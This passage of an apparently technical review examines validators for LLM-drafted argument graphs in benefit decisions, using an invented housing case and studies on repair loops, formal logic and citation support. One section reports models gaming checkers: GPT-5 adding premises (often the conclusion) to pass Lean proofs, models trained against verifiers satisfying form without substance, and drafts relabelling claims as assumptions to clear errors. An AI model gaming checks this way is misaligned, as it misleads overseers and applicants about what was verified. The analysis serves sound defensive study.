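Required(class of c) ⊆ Present(AG),

which means that everything on the list for that class must appear in the graph. This is how the validator can notice a subject that the model never mentioned. In the savings case, it would catch a draft that ignored exceptions altogether, provided that somebody had put "no exception applies" on the list.

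Local non-contradiction forbids direct conflicts between claims unless the graph records them as rebuttals or attacks. Without such a record, a graph may not contain both a claim that the applicant earns €1,520 a month and a claim that she earns €1,720. The consistency rules chosen by the office determine what counts as a conflict. Moghaddam does not explain how to settle a recorded conflict, and names conflicting claims as a subject for future work.

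Provenance completeness requires each AI-generated node to link to the model and its version, the prompt version, the retrieved excerpts and any human edits.

A program can test all five conditions without using a language model. Sharma and Kunkel (2026), in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, built a checker of this general kind for an AI system that shares out computing time between research groups. People write each obligation as a structured record and approve it. A compiler then translates the record into a test in SHACL, a standard language for checking data stored as a graph, and the same record always yields the same test. Some of the tests look for missing items, such as an explanation or a link to the model that made the decision. Another does a calculation. If two groups receive a and b hours, it fails the decision when

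|a − b| / max(a, b) > t,

where t is the largest permitted disparity.

Sharma and Kunkel also show that the choice of Π can decide whether records pass. One set of records passed under their rules for the United States and China but failed under their rules for the EU because it contained no explanation. Over 24 runs, the median check took between about 15 and 62 milliseconds, depending on the rules. They wrote the test cases by hand and checked decision records, not argument graphs, so the results show that such checks are feasible and fast, but not that the checks would catch most faults in practice.

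Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, built a validator for argument graphs that reports the exact location of each fault. It also finds circular support, which Moghaddam does not mention in the five conditions.

### From the case file to a stored graph

Moghaddam sets out the whole process as an algorithm. Its inputs are a case C and the constraints Π.

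1. The system turns the case file into a case knowledge graph, which lists the people, organisations, assets and events in the case and the relationships between them. Each has a stable identifier, so that a claim can refer to it.
2. Using that graph and Π, a search step retrieves a set of excerpts, R, that may support the claims. The system stores each excerpt under an identifier that never changes.
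3. The language model receives the knowledge graph, the excerpts, the constraints and a schema, which is a template that prescribes the types of node and their fields. It returns a draft in that form, with no free narrative, and must cite excerpts from R by their identifiers.
4. A program parses the draft into an argument graph and normalises it, so that it matches the format the rest of the system uses.
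5. The validator computes Valid(AG, Π).
6. If the result is true, the system produces a provenance record, P, and stores the graph and P together.
7. If the result is false, the system explains which constraints the graph violates and calls a repair loop.

The case knowledge graph records facts, such as who employs the applicant and the month they moved house, while the argument graph contains what follows from such facts under the rules.

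Software can enforce the schema in the third step while the language model generates its output. The model produces one token at a time, selecting each from a list of candidates, and constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the schema before the selection. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested this with five small models on 14 tasks. Without the constraint, four of the five produced some output that broke the schema, and two of them did so in more than a fifth of the tasks. With the constraint, all output from all five models was valid.

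Output that fits the schema can still be incomplete. One of Chavan's tasks called for a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without the constraint, and the schema accepted this because it required only a list of at least one action. Another model included the email, but the email's text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A drafted argument could likewise omit a mandatory check and still have the right form, so the pipeline needs to verify rule coverage as well as form.

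Larger models also make mistakes inside well-formed output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a schema. Most of the output conformed to the schema, but even the most accurate model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on text. The scoring was strict enough that "United States" counted as wrong where "American" was expected. Singh and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the figure probably understates what those models can do.

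The algorithm's validator requires provenance links in step 5, but the system produces the provenance record only in step 6, after the graph has passed. If the links did not exist until step 6, every graph with an AI-generated node would fail. The obvious fix is to attach the links during drafting and parsing, and complete the record after the graph passes.

Officials work with the result through an interface that Moghaddam describes separately from the algorithm. It displays the graph in a layout like GSN, opens the excerpt behind each claim and details of its source, and highlights assumptions and uncertainties. Officials can add notes and override the system, which is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendation. Moghaddam does not specify whether an official may also override the validator and store a graph that has failed.

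### An invented housing-benefit case

The following case is invented. A town pays a housing benefit to applicants who meet three requirements. The office must have verified the applicant's identity, her mean net income over the last three months must be at most €1,600 a month, and she must have lived in the town for at least 12 months. An applicant submits payslips for €1,480, €1,520 and €1,560. Her mean income is therefore

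(1,480 + 1,520 + 1,560) / 3 = 4,560 / 3 = €1,520,

which is below the limit. The population register shows that she has lived in the town for 14 months.

The language model drafts a graph with the conclusion that she qualifies. The graph includes her income and residence, with evidence for both, but leaves out the identity check. A reader could easily miss the omission because everything in the draft is correct and well supported.

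The draft passes the validator's checks on evidence, sources, consistency and provenance links. The validator then looks up the class of the top-level claim, "qualifies for housing benefit". Π lists three required subclaims for that class, but the graph contains only two. The validator rejects the draft for failing rule coverage and returns a message such as "Claim C0: required subclaim 'identity verified' is missing."

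For the repair, the system searches the file again and retrieves a note of a passport check that a clerk made at the counter. The model adds the missing requirement, claim and evidence. The repaired graph has these nodes and links:

| Node | Type | Content | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Claim | The applicant qualifies for the housing benefit | None (top-level claim) |
| S1 | Inference | An applicant who meets all three requirements qualifies | C0 |
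| C1 | Claim | The office has verified her identity (added in the repair) | S1 |
| C2 | Claim | Her mean net income is €1,520 a month, within the limit | S1 |
| C3 | Claim | She has lived in the town for 14 months, longer than required | S1 |
| R1 | Rule | The office must verify the applicant's identity (added in the repair) | C1 |
| R2 | Rule | Mean net income over three months must be at most €1,600 a month | C2 |
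| R3 | Rule | The applicant must have lived in the town for at least 12 months | C3 |
| E1 | Evidence | The clerk's note of the passport check (added in the repair) | C1 |
| E2, E3, E4 | Evidence | The three payslips | C2 |
| E5 | Evidence | The entry in the population register | C3 |
| A1 | Assumption | The payslips show all of her income | C2 |
| U1 | Uncertainty | She may have moved in some time before or after she registered | C3 |

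The repaired graph passes, and the system stores it. C1, C2 and C3 each have evidence, and they support C0 through S1. Clerks' notes, payslips and the register are all sources the office has authorised. All three required subclaims are present, no two claims conflict, and each model-written node has its provenance links.

Assumption A1 shows a gap in the algorithm. Moghaddam wants a person to approve each assumption, but the validator checks only that each one is labelled, and the algorithm has no approval step between validation and storage. The graph could therefore enter the record before anyone has asked the applicant whether she has a second job. An office could close the gap by adding the official's approval to the conditions.

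The arithmetic also needs its own rule. If the model had written €1,250 instead of €1,520, the claim would still have had three genuine payslips as evidence, and none of the five conditions requires the validator to recalculate a mean. The office could add a calculation to Π, similar to Sharma and Kunkel's test for disparity, as long as the graph stored the three amounts as numbers.

### When the repair does not work

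The repair in the example succeeds because the file contains the clerk's note. If nobody had checked the applicant's passport, the model could rewrite the graph repeatedly and still not find the missing evidence. The office should then ask the applicant to bring her passport, but the algorithm has no step for requesting new evidence.

Moghaddam's algorithm calls the repair loop without defining it. According to the accompanying text, the loop may search for evidence again, regenerate part of the argument or use a person's corrections, and it continues until the graph meets all the requirements. There is no limit on attempts and no specified result for a case that never passes. The loop receives the case, the constraints and the list of violations, but not the rejected draft. If the algorithm is taken literally, the model would have to start again each time and might introduce new errors into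 the parts that were right.

The missing limit would matter less if repairs usually worked. If each attempt had an independent chance p of passing, a case would have a (1 − p)ᵏ chance of still being unresolved after k attempts. If p were one half, only one case in eight would remain unresolved after three attempts. In the case without a passport check, p is zero for any truthful draft, and more attempts only give the model more chances to write something that satisfies the check in form but not in substance.

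Measurements from similar systems suggest that attempts are not independent and that most of the improvement from repairs comes from the first one. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a pipeline in which an ordinary program selects credit cards to suit a person's spending and a language model explains the selection. The model lists its claims separately, each with the evidence, names and figures it relies on, and a fixed checker compares these with the program's output. Claims that fail go back to the model with specific error messages.

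Before any repair, 19.7% of the claims from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, passed the checker. One repair raised this to 28.0%. For the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, one repair raised the share from 52.1% to 54.3%. A second repair for Sonnet added 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.8, so it may have had no effect. Many rejected claims were not false. For example, the checker rejected "2400.0" where the program had written "2400.00".

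In Gupta's results, all 841 of Sonnet's claims that were still faulty after one repair cited the wrong kind of evidence for their type, such as a claim about a card's fee that did not cite the fee calculation. Clear error messages were not enough to correct this. The repair also reduced the number of valid claims per explanation from 7.15 to 6.67, so Sonnet improved its pass rate partly by claiming less. Rule coverage would prevent a model from dropping required claims, but the model could still drop an optional one that a reader would have wanted.

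Gupta's system deletes the claims that fail and shows the user the rest. Moghaddam's validator has to be stricter, because a benefit decision without its identity check is defective. As a result, a single faulty claim holds up the whole graph. If each of ten claims independently had a 95% chance of passing, the complete draft would pass only about 60% of the time.

Other systems limit the number of repairs. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about financial documents. To keep the cost predictable, it allows one repair and then marks the claim as having insufficient evidence. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows up to three rounds for answers to legal questions. If an answer still fails its format check, the system marks it as failed and returns it with a record of every round. In tests, 98.6% of runs passed in the first round and the other 13 failed all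 three, so rewriting never fixed a failed answer.

Rewriting can also make answers worse. Qian and colleagues tried a version that accepted an answer only if a second AI component judged nearly all of its claims to be supported. The system then rewrote almost every answer, and the quality fell from round to round. The share of answers with the right conclusion and only genuine citations dropped from 70.8% to 48.1%. The second component's judgements were less reliable than a fixed check, so the result does not transfer directly to Moghaddam's validator. It still shows that a system should keep earlier drafts, since the latest may not be the best.

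A sensible limit for the housing office would be one or two automatic repairs. After that, an official receives the last draft and the list of violations, and can tell whether the model failed to use a document in the file or the file lacks one.

### What Moghaddam offers as evaluation

Moghaddam evaluates the proposal by reasoning about its design, arguing that the relevant properties follow from the architecture and can be established without measuring predictive performance. The main result is the invariant that, in every stored graph, each claim has admissible evidence or is labeled as an assumption. The algorithm stores a graph only if Valid(AG, Π) is true, which requires this property. The invariant therefore holds as long as the program contains no errors and nobody can write to the record by another route.

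The other two arguments have the same form. An auditor can trace which model drafted a node and who approved it because the system stores a provenance record with every graph. A draft that omits a required step cannot advance because rule coverage blocks it. Moghaddam adds a small example graph with a top-level claim, subclaims, evidence and assumptions.

These arguments are sound, but they don't show whether the process would work in an office. Moghaddam names no language model or set of cases and reports no measurements, so nobody knows how often a first draft would pass, how many repairs a typical case would need, or whether an official would finish sooner than by writing the reasons herself. The claim that generative AI speeds up writing arguments depends on these figures. One of the research questions is which constraints contribute most to a useful evaluation. To answer it, researchers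 would have to switch off one condition at a time and count the faults that get through.

Moghaddam acknowledges that retrieval reduces unsupported statements but does not eliminate them, and that turning a policy into machine-checkable rules requires decisions that may lose some of the context. In the housing case, somebody has to decide whether an expired passport verifies an identity, and whether three months of payslips are a fair measure of income for a waiter who earns most of hers in summer. The validator would apply these decisions identically to every applicant, including those for whom they are wrong. It also cannot establish that the rules are unbiased or just, so Moghaddam relies on audits, documentation standards and other oversight outside the system for that.

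## What does passing the automatic checks prove?

A graph that meets Moghaddam's five conditions is complete in form, but its claims may still be false. For any argument graph AG that the validator accepts under the constraints Π, the condition on evidence guarantees this:

Valid(AG, Π) ⇒ for every claim c in AG, Assumption(c) OR there is an evidence node e such that Link(e, c) AND Admissible(e).

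Assumption(c) means that c is labelled "assumption", Link(e, c) means that the graph links e to c, and Admissible(e) means that e meets the condition on admissible sources. None of these depends on the content of e. A payslip is admissible whatever amount it shows, and its link to a claim about income counts even if the amount contradicts the claim.

Moghaddam's conclusion that unsupported claims cannot enter the record holds only if "unsupported" means "with neither a link nor a label". Moghaddam concedes that linking a claim to a source does not make it correct. Rejection does not prove a claim false either, since a true claim fails if the document that would prove it is missing from the file.

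### A false claim that passes

Suppose that the payslips in the housing-benefit case show €1,480, €1,650 and €1,730. The applicant's mean income is then

(1,480 + 1,650 + 1,730) / 3 = 4,860 / 3 = €1,620,

which is €20 over the limit, so she does not qualify. The model nevertheless drafts the claim "Her mean net income is €1,480 a month, within the limit" and cites only the first payslip.

The validator accepts the draft. The claim links to evidence, and payslips are an authorised source. The required subclaim about income is present, and no other claim in the graph contradicts it. The provenance links are complete. They may list the other two payslips among the excerpts the search step retrieved, but no condition requires the validator to compare that list with what the claim cites.

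The office could add a rule to Π that an income claim must cite three payslips. That rule would stop this draft, but not one that cited three payslips from the previous year. Another rule could check the dates, and a third could recalculate the mean. Each rule catches a mistake that somebody foresaw and could express in terms of the data in the graph.

Rule coverage has a loophole of its own, depending on how a programmer writes it. If the model writes the class of the top-level claim as "housing support" and Π contains only "housing benefit", the search for required subclaims may return an empty list. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the test

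∅ ⊆ Present(AG)

is true, and the graph passes without any check on identity, income or residence. The remedy is simple: the validator should reject any class it does not recognise.

### Could repairs teach the model to satisfy the form?

Suppose the validator rejects a draft because the claim "The office has verified her identity" has no evidence. The office wants the model to find the clerk's note of the passport check, but that note may not exist. The model can always remove the error message by attaching some other admissible excerpt, such as the page of the application form that shows her name, or by relabeling the claim as an assumption. Even a graph with no evidence meets the condition on evidence if it labels every claim as an assumption.

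Within a single case, the error message is only added to the model's input, so the model learns nothing permanent. A lasting habit could develop if the office trained the model on graphs that had passed, or if its engineers kept rewording the prompt until more drafts passed. Both methods favour any draft that passes the validator, including drafts with irrelevant excerpts. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has measured how often it would happen with argument graphs.

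The closest measurements come from formal proof. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into the language of the proof checker Lean and then prove or disprove a conclusion. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so a model could succeed by adding a premise that wasn't in the problem. When the models translated and proved in one pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure instead, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

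The result changed when the task was split into two stages. The first stage fixed the premises, and the second had up to three attempts to supply a proof without altering them. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added premises in some runs but not others, the runs with additions took 2.06 attempts on average and the others took 1.31, which is consistent with GPT-5 adding premises after failed proofs.

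Comparing the two stages exposed these additions. DeepSeek-R1 made almost none, but it mistranslated some premises in the first stage, which the comparison could not detect. In one case, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both into the same formula, so the proof was trivial.

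Training against a checker can make such behaviour more likely. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained this way produced answers that met the checker's criteria but avoided the reasoning the task was meant to require. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a related problem in software, where a model writes a specification so weak that proving it is easy and pointless. A drafting model could likewise write weak claims. "The applicant has supplied evidence of her income" is easier to support than "Her income is within the limit", and a loosely written coverage rule might accept either.

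An office can look for this pattern by comparing each repaired draft with the draft the validator rejected. The official should start with claims that became assumptions and evidence that appeared only after an error message.

### Which properties can a program check?

Bąba and Chudziak divide the properties of a generated argument graph into three kinds. Structural properties concern the graph's shape and the form of its entries. Semantic, or logical, properties follow from the rules of the formal system in which the graph is written. The remaining properties depend on context and the meaning of language, so they have no exact test.

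| Question about the housing graph | Kind | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does every claim have a link to evidence or a label? | Structural | A short program |
| Does any claim support itself through a loop? | Structural | A short program |
| Do the quoted words occur in the source? | Structural | A text search |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises under the stated rules? | Logical | A logic solver |
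| Does the conclusion survive the recorded objections? | Logical | A logic solver |
| Is a payslip good evidence of a waiter's income? | Judgement | A person, perhaps with help from a model |
| Does the file contain a relevant document that the graph ignores? | Judgement | A person, perhaps with help from a model |

Moghaddam's conditions are almost entirely structural. The non-contradiction condition can check more than structure, but only what the office's consistency rules cover. Bąba and Chudziak recommend starting with the exact check that uses the fewest resources and using a language model only for what exact checks can't settle. Many existing systems instead use a second language model to review everything, including the structure.

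### A fixed program and a language-model reviewer compared

To test this practice, Bąba and Chudziak took 112 short texts for which people had already drawn argument graphs. The graphs contained 576 statements and 385 arguments. The researchers then made 404 copies of the graphs and introduced one defect into each. Gemini 3.7 Flash, using instructions from a published reviewing system, reviewed every original and every defective copy three times, for a total of 1,548 calls.

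| Defect | Graphs | Found in at least one run | Found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two nodes with the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a node that does not exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Circular support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The deterministic validator found all 404 defects. This score follows from the study's design, because the program tests for exactly these defects and the researchers had discarded the one damaged graph on which it reported something else. The reviewer's recall, the share of defects it found, was nearly as high. It rarely missed even loops, which a reader can detect only by following a chain of links. But these graphs had only three to ten nodes, while even the small housing-benefit graph has 15. Earlier research found that language models get worse at such tasks as graphs grow.

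The two methods differed more on the undamaged graphs. The reviewer objected to 11 of the 112 (9.8%), although their structure was correct. Given the sample size, the true rate is plausibly between about 6% and 17%. The reviewer also changed its verdict between identical runs on 6.2% of the graphs. The validator made no false objections and never changed its verdict between runs. It took about a millisecond per graph, while the reviewer's median time was 2.8 seconds.

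Many of the false objections concerned exceptions. The reviewer objected to 13.8% of the graphs that contained an exception and to 5.6% of the others, sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. Benefit rules have many exceptions, so a housing office might see a higher rate of false objections than the average. In a repair loop, each false objection would send a correct draft back for rewriting.

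The last part of the study showed a weakness shared by both methods. The same model added details to the graphs, including the type of reasoning behind each argument, such as an appeal to expert opinion. The schema listed the permitted values for three other fields, and the model never entered a value outside those lists. For the type of reasoning, the schema allowed any text, with only an instruction to follow a standard classification. In 24 of the 112 graphs, the model entered at least one value that isn't in that classification. The validator had no list to check the values against, and the reviewer had no criterion for objecting to them.

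Moghaddam's proposal has a similar gap because it does not list the link types. A model could invent a link called "partly supports", and the validator could not determine whether it satisfies the condition on evidence.

The study covers one collection of texts, one schema and one reviewing model. Its case for fixed structural checks depends little on those choices, because programs that run such checks are fast and consistent. The rate of false objections depends on all three, and a stronger reviewing model might lower it. Bąba and Chudziak have not yet built the layer of logical checks they recommend.

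### Does the conclusion survive the recorded objections?

The standard theory for such checks comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). It represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The theory leaves out the arguments' content and how their authors built them. An argument is acceptable if every attack on it can be answered.

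Suppose that the original housing-benefit file, with a mean income of €1,520, also contains a letter from a café about wages. Three arguments arise:

- A: The applicant qualifies, because her income is below the limit.
- B: Her income is above the limit, because the café also pays her.
- C: The letter concerns another person with the same name.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. To find out which arguments to accept, Dung defines a function F. For any set S of arguments, F(S) contains every argument whose attackers all come under attack from members of S. Starting from the empty set gives

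F(∅) = {C}
F({C}) = {A, C}
F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

C enters the set first because nothing attacks it. C defeats B, the only objection to A, so A enters next. After that, the set no longer changes. The smallest set that F leaves unchanged, which Dung calls the grounded extension, is {A, C}. *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* (Caminada, 2008) expresses the same result by labelling A and C "in" and B "out".

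A third label, "undecided", covers conflicts that the graph cannot resolve. For example, the population register may show that the applicant has moved out of the town, while her landlord writes that she still lives there. Each argument attacks the other, so F(∅) is empty and both remain undecided. Dung also defines a more permissive standard that lets a reasoner adopt either side. The grounded standard suits an official record better because it leaves the conflict open until somebody resolves it.

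Moghaddam cites Dung's theory, but the validator requires only that the graph record a conflict and does not calculate which arguments survive. A graph containing A and B but not C could meet all five conditions even though the objection it records defeats its conclusion. Bąba and Chudziak's proposed logical layer would flag such a graph for review.

The calculation uses only the objections that somebody has recorded. An argument without attackers belongs to F(∅), however weak it is. In the variant with the three higher payslips, no node contains €1,650 or €1,730, so nothing attacks the claim that the applicant earns €1,480, and the false conclusion is in the grounded extension.

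### Turning claims into logic

A solver can do more if it has access to what the claims say. CLARISSA, a set of tools for assurance cases funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, translates each claim into a simple formal pattern. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe the method, with Rushby among the co-authors. Every claim becomes a statement that an object has a property in an environment. Their main example is an assurance case for ArduCopter, an open-source control system for drones. The claim "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment" becomes

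claim([arducopter_software], [fit_for_purpose], [arducopterEnv]).

Whoever writes the case enters the three parts by hand or has a language model suggest them. A program then exports the whole case as logic, turning arguments into rules and items of evidence into facts. A defeater, a recorded reason to doubt part of the case, becomes a statement that counts against a claim.

The exported case goes to s(CASP), a solver that starts from the top-level claim and works backwards through the rules to the facts. If it proves the claim, it prints the chain of reasoning. If it fails, the user can use it to prove the negation of the claim, and the explanation shows the missing premise or the unanswered defeater.

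People can also add rules about what the claims mean. Consistency rules list properties that cannot hold together, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks". Adequacy rules list the properties that must be established beneath a claim to support it. For ArduCopter, these included that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous (does no unacceptable harm). Completeness rules apply one requirement to every object of a type, for instance that engineers have finished every assessment. Someone who understands the subject has to write these rules, but they can be reused for later versions of the case.

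In the housing-benefit case, a suitable rule would be

within_limit(x) ← payslip(x, 1, a) AND payslip(x, 2, b) AND payslip(x, 3, c) AND (a + b + c)/3 ≤ 1,600,

where the second entry in each payslip is the month and the third is the amount. The solver could not prove the claim from the first payslip alone. Given all three, it would calculate €1,620, and the proof would fail. This is a real improvement on counting links, provided that the amounts in the graph match the payslips. The solver treats evidence as fact, so a forged or misread payslip leads to a valid proof of a false claim.

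s(CASP) can use default negation, which treats a statement as false if the solver cannot prove it. This means nobody has to list every exception that does not apply. But the solver could then prove "no exception applies" merely because the file contains no record of one. That conclusion is unsafe unless an official has looked for exceptions.

Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases in aviation and nuclear power, but not how many errors the tools found or missed.

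Another translation, *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025), turns the GSN standard into a formal vocabulary with 58 rules. If an assumption is false, the rules mark the goals that depend on it as false too, but they do not mark a goal as true just because its assumption is true. A program can safely pass on failures this way, but not successes, because a true assumption is only one of the things a goal needs.

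### What is lost when language becomes logic?

All these logical checks apply to the translation, so they are only as reliable as it is. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) tested how well a language model does this translation, using 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the result back into English for comparison with the original.

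| Result of the comparison | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Minor differences, meaning kept | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

Simple statements usually survived, and the losses were mostly in qualifiers and subordinate clauses. "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and one claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". In a safety case, a qualifier may be the point of the claim. Qualifiers also matter in welfare decisions, because "income" and "net income after maintenance payments" can put the same applicant on different sides of a limit.

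Checking a formal claim by translating it back into English can hide errors. Bloomfield gives the example of a heading in a safety case, "Threat assessment by system architecture". It has no verb, so the model has to add one. If the model adds "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed", the English translation will repeat "is adequate". The reader sees a fluent sentence that agrees with the formal version, and the original has no verb to contradict it. Bloomfield recommends sending such fragments to a person before translation, and suggests that a claim that is hard to formalise may need attention in any case.

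The test used an early-2025 model and a very simple format. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, a richer logic and 227 rules from Texas law on traffic and wildlife. Their method adds a third translation. The model turns a rule x into a formula y₁, translates y₁ back into English as x′, and turns x′ into a second formula y₂. A solver then tests whether

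y₁ ≡ y₂,

which means that the two formulas are true in exactly the same situations. Depending on the model and the type of law, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at the first attempt. After up to three rounds of repair, in which the same model identified the faulty step, between 79% and 86% passed.

Passing the automatic checks was a useful sign that a rule had kept its meaning, but it was no guarantee. Amrollahi and colleagues also used a smaller language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Across their experiments with repair, the model flagged a marked change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed and 29% of those that had not. These figures are approximate because the smaller model makes mistakes on legal text.

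The equivalence test misses any error that appears in both formulas. Suppose a rule requires 12 months of residence, not counting time in temporary accommodation. If the first formula omits the exclusion, the English reconstruction and the second formula will omit it too. The solver will correctly report that the two formulas are equivalent, even though both are wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead compares the reconstruction with the original text. The model that writes the reconstruction is not given the original, so it cannot copy the missing words from it. The method also numbers every requirement in the policy and matches each one to a formal rule, which should reveal any exclusion without a matching rule.

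In the Texas study, the rules that no repair fixed often contained exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else. Benefit law has many such rules. For example, an income limit may rise with the number of children, and a translation that omits this dependency gives every family the same limit. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule separately, although another section of the statute may define a rule's terms or suspend its obligations.

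### Who decides how to encode a vague rule?

Some rules have no single correct translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that ordinary language is often too ambiguous to identify one formal concept. Even the GSN standard, which specialists wrote to be precise, could be interpreted in more than one way. Momcilovic and colleagues went through the whole text three times, recorded the reason for each translation and had every co-author review the results.

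Suppose the housing rule requires an applicant to have "lived in the town" for 12 months, and a student spent four of those months at a university elsewhere. A programmer who encodes the requirement as 12 months in the population register, or who subtracts every absence longer than 30 days, has decided the student's case. Either rule may be defensible, but choosing one is a legal decision that the programmer may not notice making. Moghaddam does not say who should make such decisions.

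Courts must answer similar questions in public. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a judge deciding whether a park's ban on vehicles covers ambulances. Ideally, the judge gives reasons that others can criticise or appeal against, and that later courts can use to explain why a new case differs. If a language model settles the meaning while translating the rule, there may be no such reasons.

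An office can avoid this by leaving some terms out of the code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think that only prescriptive rules are easy to encode and that a person must decide wherever the law calls for judgement. The 12-month count is prescriptive, but deciding whether the applicant "lived" in the town takes judgement. The validator could count the months and require an official to sign a finding, with reasons, that the applicant lived in the town for that time. It would check that the finding exists, and the official would be responsible for its content.

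For the terms that the office does encode, an official with authority over the rule should approve the translation, and the office should keep the original wording beside it. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that formalising assurance arguments is worthwhile, partly because it may restrict the audience to people who can read formal logic, which few benefit applicants can. The student needs a plain-language statement that the office counts only months in the register, so that she can argue that the law sets no such limit. If she wins, the office has to correct the rule in Π and reopen the earlier refusals that depended on it.

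## Does the cited evidence support the claim?

In the housing-benefit case, three payslips support the claim that the applicant's mean net income is €1,520 a month, but only if she has no other income. The premise that she has none is the warrant, which authors often leave unstated. The repaired graph contains it as assumption A1 only because the model happened to generate it. Without A1, the graph would still meet all five of Moghaddam's conditions.

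A citation exists if the payslip is in the file and shows the quoted amount. It is relevant if the payslip records this applicant's pay in the right months. It is sufficient only if the payslip, together with anything else the claim cites, establishes everything the claim states. A text search can confirm that a citation exists, but judging relevance and sufficiency depends on what the claim means. Passing all three checks doesn't show that the model relied on the payslip when it drafted the claim.

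### How often do citations fall short?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured these stages separately in medicine. They gave 14 models 222 artificial clinical questions, with relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, and a language model judged how much of the claim the quotation supported. The judging model agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

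The table gives results for six of the models, as shares of all the claims each one made.

| Model | Genuine quotation | Supports at least part of the claim | Supports the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
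| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

The stronger models almost always found a real and relevant passage, but even the best of the 14 did not fully support more than a fifth of its claims. Usually the claim included a detail that was missing from the quotation. One answer advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient from the twelfth week, while the quotation recommended aspirin without a starting date. Less often, a model overstated the strength of a recommendation or the range of patients it covered. In a benefit decision, the same kind of error could change "may refuse" to "must refuse".

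A claim can be true even if its cited evidence does not fully support it. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections again, the share of claude-opus-5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Claude-opus-5 had often quoted too little of the available evidence. An argument graph can include the missing passages, because a claim may link to several excerpts. Telling the models to support every point of a claim improved most of their results, but some claims still lacked full support. The test was also favourable because the guidelines always contained the answer, whereas a benefit file may not.

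Models did poorly when they cited sources more freely. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. A single unsupported statement is enough for a long answer to fail that test. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

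*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models notice bad citations in legal texts written by others. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. The models received the passage and the text of the cited page. They caught 93–100% of the wrong cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. When they missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the same topic. In a benefit graph, a comparable error would be a link to the right regulation but the wrong paragraph.

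Stricter checking also produced more false alarms. On citations in court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but objected to 34.9% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and objected to 4.1%. Some of the altered pages may still have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels in only 84–88% of the cases they reviewed.

Giving a model the relevant statutes helps it cite the law more than it helps it apply the law to the facts. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had law faculty mark 189 exam answers from three older models. When the prompt included sample answers but no statutes, 11 of 32 expert comments mentioned missing or incorrect statutes. When the prompt also included the relevant statutes, this fell to 6 of 36. Complaints about weak application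 of the law to the facts barely changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. The comments were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

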